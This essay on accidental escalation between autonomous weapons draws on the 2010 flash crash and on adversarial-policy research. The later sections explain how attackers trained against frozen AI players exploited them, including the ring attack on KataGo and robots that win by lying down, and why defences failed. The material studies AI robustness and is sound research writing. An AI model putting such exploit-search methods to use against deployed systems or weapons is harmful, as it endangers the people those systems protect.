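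Perrow's accidents require a complex system, whose parts can affect each other in ways its designers did not foresee. The system must also be tightly coupled, so that a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. His standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A seal leaked, and the moisture got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened to let off pressure, as it should, but it stuck open, and its indicator light also failed. This first sequence of events took 13 seconds. The operators, who had about 2,000 alarms in their control room, needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck one.

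Each of these faults was minor and, in principle, preventable. For Perrow, the essence of the accident was "the interaction of multiple failures that are not in a direct operational sequence". Designers can protect against a leaking seal or a stuck valve, but they can't check every combination of small faults in a plant with thousands of parts. Scharre interprets the 2003 shootdowns of two friendly aircraft by American Patriot air defence batteries in the same way.

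The theory's best-known claim, that such accidents are inevitable over a long enough time, is not very informative, because anything with a fixed chance above zero will happen eventually. If one border encounter in 10,000 runs out of control and there are 100 encounters a day, the two sides should expect three or four runaway incidents a year. With one encounter a week, they should expect one in about 190 years. A government would treat those two situations very differently. The theory's more useful claim is that designers of complex systems often can't calculate the rate, because they haven't foreseen the failures they would need to count. Scharre accepts that the rate can fall, as it has in nuclear power and spaceflight.

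Scharre's own argument is that competition makes normal accidents worse. Unlike a nuclear plant, a weapon operates among people who want it to fail. Opponents keep their algorithms secret, so nobody can study in advance how they will interact. Each side also has a reason to act faster than the other, which tightens the coupling and leaves people less time to intervene. And if an enemy can predict what a weapon will do, it can exploit that behaviour, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking.

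Scharre illustrates the lack of information with a false alarm in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches. Moscow could have asked Washington over their hotline, but as Scharre points out, the Americans would have denied a real attack too, so their answer would have been useless. Two programs in a border incident would have a similar problem even if they could communicate by radio, since neither side could safely let its program rely on the other's messages.

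Petrov had minutes to think, and he could draw on knowledge of nuclear strategy that was not in the warning system. Scharre's argument for keeping people in control depends on both the time and the knowledge. He measures the risk of an autonomous system by how much harm it could do before a person corrects it. By that measure, a slow weapon with a small magazine and a poor program may be tolerable when a fast one with a large magazine and a good program is not.

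### Why the two sides cannot rehearse

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer, who both belonged to the campaign group ICRAC, apply similar reasoning to the start of a war. They imagine a severe crisis in which two countries have swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other. If one swarm attacks first, it may destroy the other before it can fire back, so the software on each side has to respond to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second. A glint of sunlight that resembles a rocket flame, an unexpected manoeuvre or a simple malfunction could set off a counter-attack when no attack had taken place, and the other swarm would have to respond to it.

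Engineers would normally test for problems like this, but Altmann and Sauer argue that the nature of military conflict prevents the two sides from testing or training for the interaction beforehand. A test would need both programs, and each side has only one. They add that nobody could work out all the possible outcomes in advance anyway. In a separate discussion of how to verify a ban, they give two reasons why sharing code would not solve the problem: no state would let others inspect the software that runs its weapons, and a state that did could install a different version minutes after the inspectors left.

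This is right about the actual encounter, but some testing is still useful. A's engineers can't test against B's program, but they can build a hundred imaginary opponents, with factors from 0.5 to 1.5, and find that trouble begins at 0.83. Spies, captured drones and observation of the other side's exercises might then give them some idea of B's factor. They would still be guessing about kinds of behaviour that none of the hundred displays, which is the problem of the unlisted countermeasure again. B's program may also behave differently in a crisis from the way it behaves in exercises, and its owners have good reason to make sure it does.

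Altmann and Sauer concede that the escalation they describe would not occur if only one side had autonomous weapons. That limits the argument to wars between fairly well-equipped opponents, though they expect the weapons to spread easily because software is easy to copy and steal. They cite two civilian cases as evidence that the danger is not only theoretical. In the case of the book on Amazon, a seller eventually stepped in and nobody had paid the absurd price, but the other case did real damage.

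### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No news explained either movement. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their staffs' findings on 30 September. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises them in detail.

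According to the regulators' account, investors were worried about government debt in Europe, and by 2.30 p.m. in New York the Dow was already down about 2.5 per cent. Much of the account concerns the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares and trades entirely by computer. Standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion, so less money was available to absorb a large sale.

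At 2.32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took. Such a rule is sensible enough, since a busy market can presumably absorb more, and a seller who accounts for only 9 per cent of the trade shouldn't disturb it much. The company had once made a sale of similar size partly by hand, over five hours.

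The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and avoid holding much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2.41 and 2.44. While doing so they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, much of it back and forth, and the fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. But volume was no longer a good measure of how much the market could absorb, because each contract was counted again every time it changed hands.

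Between 2.45:13 and 2.45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators called this passing around of contracts a "hot potato" effect. Under the 9 per cent rule, trading of 27,000 contracts would trigger the sale of another 2,430, even though the high-frequency traders had taken only about 200 off the market. Standing offers to buy E-minis fell to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's figure.

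At 2.45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. The fund's program kept selling as the price rose, and stopped at 2.51.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms' trading systems had shut down automatically when prices moved too far, and their managers had to decide whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would cancel trades later, and whether a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about. Some firms stopped offering to buy at all. The remaining orders were filled at "stub quotes", absurdly low or high prices that dealers had posted only because the rules required a quote. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51 in about four minutes, and Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000.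 After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60 per cent away from their 2.40 levels.

On this account, no program malfunctioned. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used records that identified the account behind every E-mini transaction on the day of the crash and the three days before. It found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on ordinary days. The combined inventories of all the short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so these traders could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 and had never been set up to. The paper is not an independent check on the regulators, however, because the researchers had been CFTC employees or contractors and the official report drew on an early version of their work.

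### The dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected the day after the report came out. It said that the fund had made less than 5 per cent of the sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and that it sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. CME Group had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but its figures may well be correct without refuting the regulators' case. Total sales include contracts that traders passed back and forth, which makes the fund's share look smaller. Between 2.32 and 2.45, the longer-term investors who were selling sold about 80,000 contracts net, and the fund's program accounted for about 35,000 of those, more than two-fifths.

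Nanex, a market data company, put more weight on delays in the systems that distribute prices. According to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), it also concluded that the fund's program only posted its own offers and waited, and never took up other traders'. Menkveld and Yueshen, using data from the fund, found that about half of its sell orders were the more aggressive kind, which take up standing offers. Their own paper, also called *The Flash Crash*, suggests another mechanism. Traders normally keep a share's price similar across exchanges by buying where it is cheap and selling where it is expensive. This stopped working before the crash, and according to an account in INSEAD Knowledge, the stocks whose prices first diverged across exchanges were also the first to crash.

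In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash. His program placed four to six very large sell orders a few steps away from the current price and kept moving them so that nobody would accept them. Other traders and their programs would see what looked like heavy selling and react. CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that on the day of the crash the program changed its orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. The orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all offers to sell before Sarao cancelled them at 2.40 p.m. New York time, just before the steepest fall. He admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the market, but did not admit causing the crash.

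Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, had argued ten months earlier that he probably didn't. They examined the full record of E-mini orders, millisecond by millisecond, and found that large orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no effect on later prices. They called it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash, and judged the regulators' explanation consistent with the data. But they could not rule him out. If some trading programs monitored imbalances that far from the current price, his orders could have driven other traders away, and nobody outside the firms knows what the programs monitored.

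Whatever the size of his part in the crash, Sarao is the closest thing in this episode to an adaptive enemy. He knew roughly how other people's programs would respond to a signal, and he supplied it. If the CFTC is right about the effect of his actions, deliberate deception and an accidental interaction between programs both contributed to the crash. A weapon's owners might find it equally hard to separate the two after a battle.

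They would also have poorer evidence than the investigators of the 2010 crash, who had time-stamped records of every order and the legal power to demand more. Even so, specialists still disagreed about the cause years later. Aldrich and colleagues give two of the reasons: analysts could not see the trading programs' specifications, and nobody can rerun that afternoon. Aldrich and colleagues also compared it with 9 August 2011, another tense day, when the exchange handled even more messages and E-mini prices followed a similar course between 2.15 and 3.15 p.m. but did not crash. Apparently similar conditions can produce very different results, so an army that had safely come through ten encounters with the enemy's machines should be cautious about the eleventh.

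### Later work on trading programs

Smaller crashes are common. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017) describes a large number of them, usually in one stock at a time, and calls their causes controversial too. Since real markets can't be rerun without the fast traders, some researchers have simulated markets instead. In *Rock around the Clock* (2014), slow and fast artificial traders share a market, and a flash crash is a fall of at least 5 per cent followed by a recovery within half an hour. Such crashes appeared repeatedly when both kinds of trader were present and never when the researchers removed the fast ones. Interaction between traders is therefore enough to produce a crash without outside news, at least among traders who follow rules the researchers wrote.

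Safety limits can also interact. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) cites the official account of the 2010 flash crash, in which most participants had strict risk limits and their programs halted when the price changed suddenly. Some high-frequency firms kept buying until they reached their own limits, then started selling. Each limit protected the firm that set it, but together the limits removed buyers and added sellers when prices were already falling.

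The military parallel would be a rule that makes a drone withdraw, or one that makes it fire its remaining missiles, once its side has lost a certain number of aircraft. Either rule might be prudent for one squadron. If neighbouring squadrons have similar rules, a few early losses could open a gap in the defence or start a barrage, and testing squadrons one at a time would not reveal this risk.

### How far markets resemble battlefields

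Markets and battlefields both contain secret programs that compete at high speed and respond to each other's actions, but a market has a referee. Scharre notes that in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'", and Altmann and Sauer make the same point about international politics. Altmann and Sauer slightly misdescribe the 2010 crash, however, by crediting circuit breakers that monitoring authorities had established. According to FOW's summary of the official report, none of the market-wide circuit breakers was triggered, and the exchange's own five-second pause stopped the fall in the E-mini. But Aldrich and colleagues found that reported prices for a large share fund had become increasingly out of date as the crash went on, and that recovery began soon after the system started labelling the late reports as late. They could not yet tell whether the pause or the labels had turned the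 market.

Regulators have since put circuit breakers on individual shares, which seem to contain crashes more than prevent them. Scharre reports that a handful trip on an average day, and that more than 1,000 did on one day in August 2015. Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards, as they did with 20,000 trades in 2010, whereas militaries cannot undo a missile strike.

Other differences make war look safer than a market. Stopping can worsen a market crash, because prices collapse when buyers leave. In the border model, if A's drones stop responding, A's factor is zero, so the product is zero whatever B's program contains, and the escalation ends without a referee. This works only if B's drones are merely reacting. If B has decided to attack, a pause by A gives B an advantage, and A's commanders may not be able to tell during the incident whether B is reacting or attacking.

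Commanders can also hold weapons back. A trading firm earns nothing while its programs are off, but an army can keep its autonomous weapons in storage for years, or release them only in a small area, for a few minutes, with a few rounds each. A drone that has to fly ten kilometres to respond gives people longer to intervene than a trading program does, though jamming and cyber operations can run closer to market speed. Two armies' autonomous weapons are also likely to have far fewer interactions in a day than trading programs had on the day of the crash, when 5.7 million E-mini contracts changed hands.

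With fewer encounters, accidents are less likely, but there are also fewer small ones to learn from. Traders have had years of mini-crashes to study, while two armies might not see clearly how their weapons interact until a crisis, when they are least likely to share what they see. The 2010 crash is good evidence that programs that work as designed can produce a result none of their owners wanted. But it is little help in estimating how often weapons would do so, because that depends on choices by commanders that have no counterpart in a stock exchange.

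### Doubts about accidental escalation

Many people who work on the subject see accidental escalation between machines as a real danger. In *Computer says, "war"?*, the introduction to a collection of articles on AI and the decision to go to war, Erskine and Miller (2026) name volatile interactions between autonomous aircraft or underwater vehicles as one way a machine could in effect start a war. They give no case in which this has happened.

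The political scientist Michael Horowitz thinks arguments like these often overestimate how foolishly militaries and their leaders will act. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) is mainly about nuclear weapons, but much of its reasoning also applies here. He argues that militaries want their systems to work, and a system with large safety flaws does not work. They test strictly and are often slow to adopt new technology, and doubts about whether anyone can fully validate AI have been a major obstacle to its use in the American armed forces. Leaders also dislike limiting their own options in a crisis, so they have reason not to give a machine the power to escalate. People who are tired, angry or badly trained also make fatal mistakes, so automating some of their decisions could reduce errors.

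Horowitz adds that speed can help, because a program that recognises a missile launch sooner gives leaders more time to think before they respond. Altmann and Sauer report a related argument from some supporters of autonomous weapons, though they disagree with the supporters' conclusions. A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it could hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. In the border model, designers can choose a low factor and the machine will stick to it, whereas a nervous crew might not.

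The argument that militaries want working systems is a strong answer to worries about defects that show up in their own tests, but a weaker answer to worries about interactions between opposing programs. Both programs on the border do what their makers intended, and B's makers could have tested theirs strictly for years without seeing an incident grow. The desire for control is a better answer, because a commander who insists on approving every shot, or at least every increase in force, stops the escalation whatever its cause. The remaining disagreement is about whether commanders will keep insisting when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, raised this doubt in 2016. In remarks that Altmann and Sauer quote, he said that the United States would delegate lethal decisions only where things happen faster than people can react, but might have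 to reconsider if a rival was more willing to trust machines.

Horowitz writes that it is too early for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. The same seems true of battlefield weapons, where war games provide some evidence about human decisions but can't include an enemy's real code. He suggests that optimists and pessimists may both be right at different times. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first, when they are also less likely to look for its errors. After some disappointments, they may trust it too little. If he is right, the danger of machines escalating by accident is greatest soon after armies adopt them, which is also when neither side has much experience of how the other's machines behave.

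His main prediction is that nuclear powers will take fewer dangerous risks with automation the more confident they are that their weapons would survive a first strike. The same idea may apply on a smaller scale to the border drones. If A's drones are safe in hardened shelters, A can wait to find out whether a shot was a mistake. If they are in the open, where B's swarm could destroy them in seconds, A may lose them by waiting, so it has a strong reason to let the program respond at once. Altmann and Sauer's crisis is of the second kind. Two armies with the same software could therefore face quite different risks of accidental war, depending on where they keep their drones.

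## Experiments that train an opponent to beat a strong AI player

A policy's exploitability depends on the opponent that does best against it. Nobody can calculate that opponent in a game as large as Go, but a computer can search for one. Researchers freeze a finished program, the victim, so that it stops learning. They then train a second program, the attacker, by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn a reward. The attacker practises only against the victim and is rewarded for winning. If the training works, it produces an adversarial policy, which beats the victim but may play badly against other opponents. Finally, the researchers test the attacker against other programs and people to see whether it is a strong player or has only found the victim's weakness.

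A frozen victim's behavior doesn't change, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment, and standard training methods work. Freezing is also realistic. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that engineers of safety-critical systems normally validate a program and then freeze it so that retraining can't introduce new faults.

When a trained opponent beats the AI player, its margin of victory shows the least by which the player can be exploited. Failing to train a winning opponent is much weaker evidence that the player is hard to exploit, because a better search might have succeeded.

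### Robots that win lying down

Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million, less than 3 per cent as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker could observe what the victim did but had no access to the victim's program.

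In one game, a two-legged robot runs for a finish line and another robot has to stop it. An ordinary blocker trained through self-play stopped the runner 47 per cent of the time. An attacker trained to beat the runner stopped it 86 per cent of the time without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why the attacker was winning, the researchers fixed the runner's information about its opponent's position at a typical starting value. With this change, the runner beat the attacker 99 per cent of the time, although it did worse than before against the ordinary blocker. So the attacker had been winning by influencing what the runner observed.

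The attacker won because it had found particular movements that worked against the runner, not merely because it was unfamiliar. Opponents that lay still or moved at random won less than 1 per cent of the time in this game, so a tester who tried out a few odd opponents would have concluded that the runner could cope with them.

In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of bouts, but two others did better. Attacks on four-legged robots mostly failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when it observes more things that its opponent controls, since the two-legged opponents had more joints to observe. That is plausible, and worrying for weapons with many sensors, but the attacks may also have failed because four-legged robots are harder to topple.

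Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's success rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had, this time by lying where the runner would trip over it.

These robots were clumsy, and perhaps only clumsy players have such weaknesses. To test this, researchers needed an AI player to attack that was much better than any human.

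### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and a search to explore how the game might continue. The more positions it searches before each move, the better it plays. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 positions, or "visits", per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

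The attacking program could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the numbers inside it. When it searched ahead, it used the network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary Go program assumes that its opponent chooses moves the way it does. KataGo's makers have published its whole training history, so the attacker could train first against an early, weak version and move on to stronger ones as it improved.

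Training the first attacker took only 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and the attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker exploited KataGo's tendency to pass too early, while the attacker was ahead under the strict scoring rules that KataGo's makers had set. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

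Then they repeated the attack on the patched program. The new attacker trained for 2,223 GPU-days, which would be about six years on a single graphics processor, or 14 per cent of the computing that KataGo had needed. It learned something quite different, which also worked on KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
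| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Searching further helps KataGo, but it still loses most of its games against the trained opponent at ten million visits per move, which take more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

The attacker loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A tester who chose KataGo's opponents by playing strength would have left the attacker out. Wang and colleagues note that Timbers and others used a similar method against a copy of AlphaZero, another Go program, and won 65 per cent of games when the copy searched 800 positions per move.

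The attacker first places a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a connected ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, KataGo has many chances to save the ring but takes none. Its network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the attacker captures the whole ring and wins.

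Every move in this attack is legal. KataGo's designers knew every possible move but could not check every sequence of moves, whereas the designers of the seeker game had not thought of smoke. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before they did.

### Other programs, and people

Wang and colleagues also tried the ring attacker, without further training, on two other superhuman Go programs. It won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player who loses to amateurs would normally win no games against such programs. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because it still predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo.

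Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, did far better by studying records of the attacker's games and then playing the same trick without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the team. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 positions per move. Other people have since used ring attacks against several more programs, including the closed-source FineArt.

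So finding the trick took most of the effort. A person who understood it could adapt it to programs that the attacker had never trained against, without running those programs' networks or playing thousands of games against them. Wang and colleagues conclude that someone could learn an attack on an open-source system and then use it on a secret one.

### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions where a ring attack was under way. Against a version from May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days. It still used rings, in a slightly different way, and its success rate rose to 47 per cent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

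In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others more thoroughly. They wanted a program that would not lose through mistakes a human would avoid, and that an attacker trained with little compute could not reliably beat.

By then, the developers' defence had been running for much longer, and later versions of KataGo had also practised on new ring positions that online players had discovered. For another defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. They also trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They did this because KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods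 of points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge a group's safety by a local method that fails on large rings.

| Defence | Wins by earlier attackers | Wins by newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | 0% | 91% at 512 visits and 65% at 4,096 (December 2023 version); 56% at 65,536 (May 2024 version) |
| Nine-round arms race | A few per cent | 81% at 512 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
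| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Each defence did well against existing attackers and failed against new ones. Nearly all the new attackers used rings again, varying the ring's size or the stones inside it. Humans find those differences trivial, but each variation was apparently a new problem for KataGo. The exception was the 91 per cent attacker, which got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from taking one back. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched further.

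The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games against the arms-race program at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096, and more training did not help. The 42 per cent win rate at 65,536 visits came from a different attacker, from the final round of the arms race, which had used about a quarter as much computing as the program it attacked.

The transformer's defeat shows that convolutional networks cannot be the whole cause. However, this transformer was smaller and weaker than KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper one would do better. They think the most likely remaining cause is self-play. A program that practises against an opponent that shares its strengths and habits may never have to deal with a large ring, so it can learn a way of judging groups that works in nearly all its games but fails badly on rings. In theory, idealised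 self-play leads to a policy that no opponent can exploit, but these programs were still well short of that even though they played far better than any human. Tseng and colleagues reached this explanation partly by elimination, since they did not train a Go program by another method for comparison.

The researchers think the attacker has the advantage, but their figures on computing are more mixed. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. The attacks seem to need little computing mainly when compared with training KataGo in the first place. The attacker also had the last chance to adapt in every test, because the experiment ended once a new attacker had won. In a war, the makers could patch the weapon again, though some weapons would already have failed by then.

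### Later attempts

Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on the Go programs of 2025 and 2026. Research on other games has made some agents harder to exploit, but attackers usually still find weaknesses.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports a hopeful result from Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. The makers of a program called Solly trained attackers against frozen versions of it. An attacker gained about 1.0 units per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones, so further self-play removed much of the weakness but not all of it. The attackers used small networks, and larger ones might have gained more.

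Another approach is league training, in which a program practises against a population of opponents, some of which specialise in finding its faults. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several methods by freezing each trained program and training an attacker against it. It concludes that league training and a related method can help. But its attackers succeeded about as often against the league-trained program (about 94 per cent of the time on either side of the game) as against programs that had learned independently (96 and 91 per cent).

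*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied opponents that can block some of a program's actions, a little like an enemy jamming one of a weapon's functions. Blocking well-chosen actions did more damage than blocking random ones, and in one family of poker games this advantage grew from 2.2 to 4.8 times as the games became larger. The programs under attack did not recover with further training.

Results like these also depend on how thoroughly testers search for successful attacks. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), researchers trained six defended agents and tested each against 432 attackers of the same type but with different training settings. The strongest 5 per cent of attackers against one defence had little in common with the strongest against another. Even a large fixed set of attacks may therefore miss the ones that work on a new defence. Search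 methods that need less computation would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, MADRID, which can find situations where trained agents fail without the need to train an attacker.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Generals.io, an online war game in which players command armies on a map and cannot see most of what the enemy is doing. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program by plain self-play for a week on four graphics processors, then entered it in the game's public rankings for two months without changing it. It won 946 of 1,147 ranked games and came first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 games to 18. Anyone could study recordings of its games, so people had a fair chance to find a weakness they could reliably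 exploit, but nothing in the rankings suggests that they did.

The Generals.io program, however, played against people and older programs, not an attacker trained to beat it. KataGo also had an excellent record against people until someone trained an attacker against it. The Generals.io result does show that a frozen program can hold out for two months against skilled opponents who adapt by ordinary practice, even in a game with hidden information.

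Designers of real interceptors, such as drones that catch other drones in nets, face the same training problem. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that programs in self-play tend to specialise against a single opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones. The remedy it describes is to keep a pool of past opponents and train more against the hardest ones. The pool still contains only the kinds of opponent that training has produced, and KataGo's training had not produced one that built rings.

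### Four days against the public

In 2019 OpenAI invited the public to look for weaknesses in OpenAI Five, a strong program that played the video game Dota 2. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base, and most of the map is hidden, as in Generals.io. On 13 April 2019 the program beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that one match could not show how the program would cope with the variety of things people might try. OpenAI also had reason to suspect weaknesses, because it knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier program for one-against-one games. OpenAI reported that humans had also beaten OpenAI Five in a match in August 2018, after the audience deliberately chose awkward characters for it to play.

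From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could play Dota 2 online against OpenAI Five. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of them (99.4 per cent). The 42 losses were to 29 different teams. In 3,140 of the wins, the human team gave up before the end. Without those games, OpenAI Five's win rate was 99.0 per cent.

The first human win came after 459 games, just over six hours into the event, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Players pooled what they learned and listed the bot's weaknesses. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said afterwards that nobody had found "the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits that human-programmed game bots suffer from".

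However, a single team accounted for ten of the 42 losses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). ONE Esports adds that the team's ten wins were consecutive and that it kept using the same strategy, split-pushing, in which players spread out and attack several parts of the map at once instead of meeting the enemy in one large fight. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts, so this team had almost certainly found something that worked repeatedly. Brockman may still have been right that it was not easy, because other teams would presumably have copied an easy method before the weekend was over.

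The 99.4 per cent win rate holds only for that mix of opponents, just as a weapon's measured reliability holds only for the enemies it was tested against. The published record doesn't show how often the ten-win team lost before its streak. OpenAI ended the experiment after four days, so nobody knows whether the strategy would have spread or whether more training would have taught the program to counter it. The program also played a reduced version of the game, with 17 of its 117 characters, and an enemy in war would not agree to such a restriction.

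People can also adapt without finding a trick. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, lost the first game of a match against KataGo and won the next two, as 권 (2026), in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, reported in a South Korean newspaper. The conditions favoured Shin, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. After one loss he worked out a better plan, which was to fill the board early with a long, well-studied sequence of moves so that KataGo had less room to catch up. KataGo used the same program throughout the match.

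### What an enemy would need

Tseng and colleagues argue that it should be easy to build a robust program for Go. The rules never change and both players see the whole board. An opponent can only place a stone or pass, so Go has no equivalent of smoke, jamming or a new kind of decoy. KataGo is also far stronger overall than any human. If its developers could not remove one known weakness under those conditions, there is little reason to trust a weapon only because it is very good on average. The weapon's maker would need to show that people had searched hard for its weaknesses, using attackers trained against that version.

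Attacking a Go program is also easier than attacking a weapon in war. Wang and colleagues had an exact copy of the victim and a perfect simulation of the game. Losing a game used up only computing time, and they always learned at once whether they had won. Suppose an enemy has 1,000 possible tactics, one of which reliably defeats a weapon. With a copy of the weapon's program and a good simulator, the enemy can try them all overnight. If it has to try them in battle, at ten engagements a day, it will need about 50 days on average to find the one that works, and the weapon will win nearly all of the roughly 500 engagements in that time.

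That calculation assumes blind trial and error, and real enemies can do better. They may capture a weapon, though extracting a working copy of its program may be hard. They may practise on a similar system, as Pelrine in effect did when he took a trick developed against one KataGo system and used it on other programs. This would matter most if armies built their weapons on the same open-source software. Enemies can also prepare in advance to learn quickly. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that trains against a large collection of opponents, including deliberately flawed ones, and then uses the history of a single session to exploit its current opponent. It is unclear how much of this would work outside a card game.

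A tactic that works in simulation also has to work physically. The attackers on KataGo could place a stone exactly where they wanted, but a tank crew may not be able to hold the right pattern under fire. The ring attack also takes many moves to set up, and an enemy has little chance to lead a munition into trouble step by step if it dives on its target within seconds. The enemy has more of a chance against a drone that patrols for hours or one that fights other drones.

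These experiments support only part of Sharkey's claim that enemies would trick a weapon into striking unintended targets. The researchers rewarded the attackers for winning, so the experiments show that a search can find ways to make a strong program fail. Some failures were specific actions, such as passing early or giving away two stones, which suggests that an attacker can sometimes lead a program into a particular mistake. But the researchers did not choose those actions in advance. A closer test of Sharkey's claim would reward the attacker only when the victim hit an object the researchers had picked beforehand, and would measure how much harder that was than making the victim miss.

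## Simulated dogfights, flight trials and war games

The researchers who attacked KataGo had an exact copy of it and could lose thousands of games while they looked for a weakness. Opponents in military trials usually get far fewer attempts, and some serve only as targets. Trial results therefore mean little unless readers know who the opponent was, what it knew and whether it could change its tactics.

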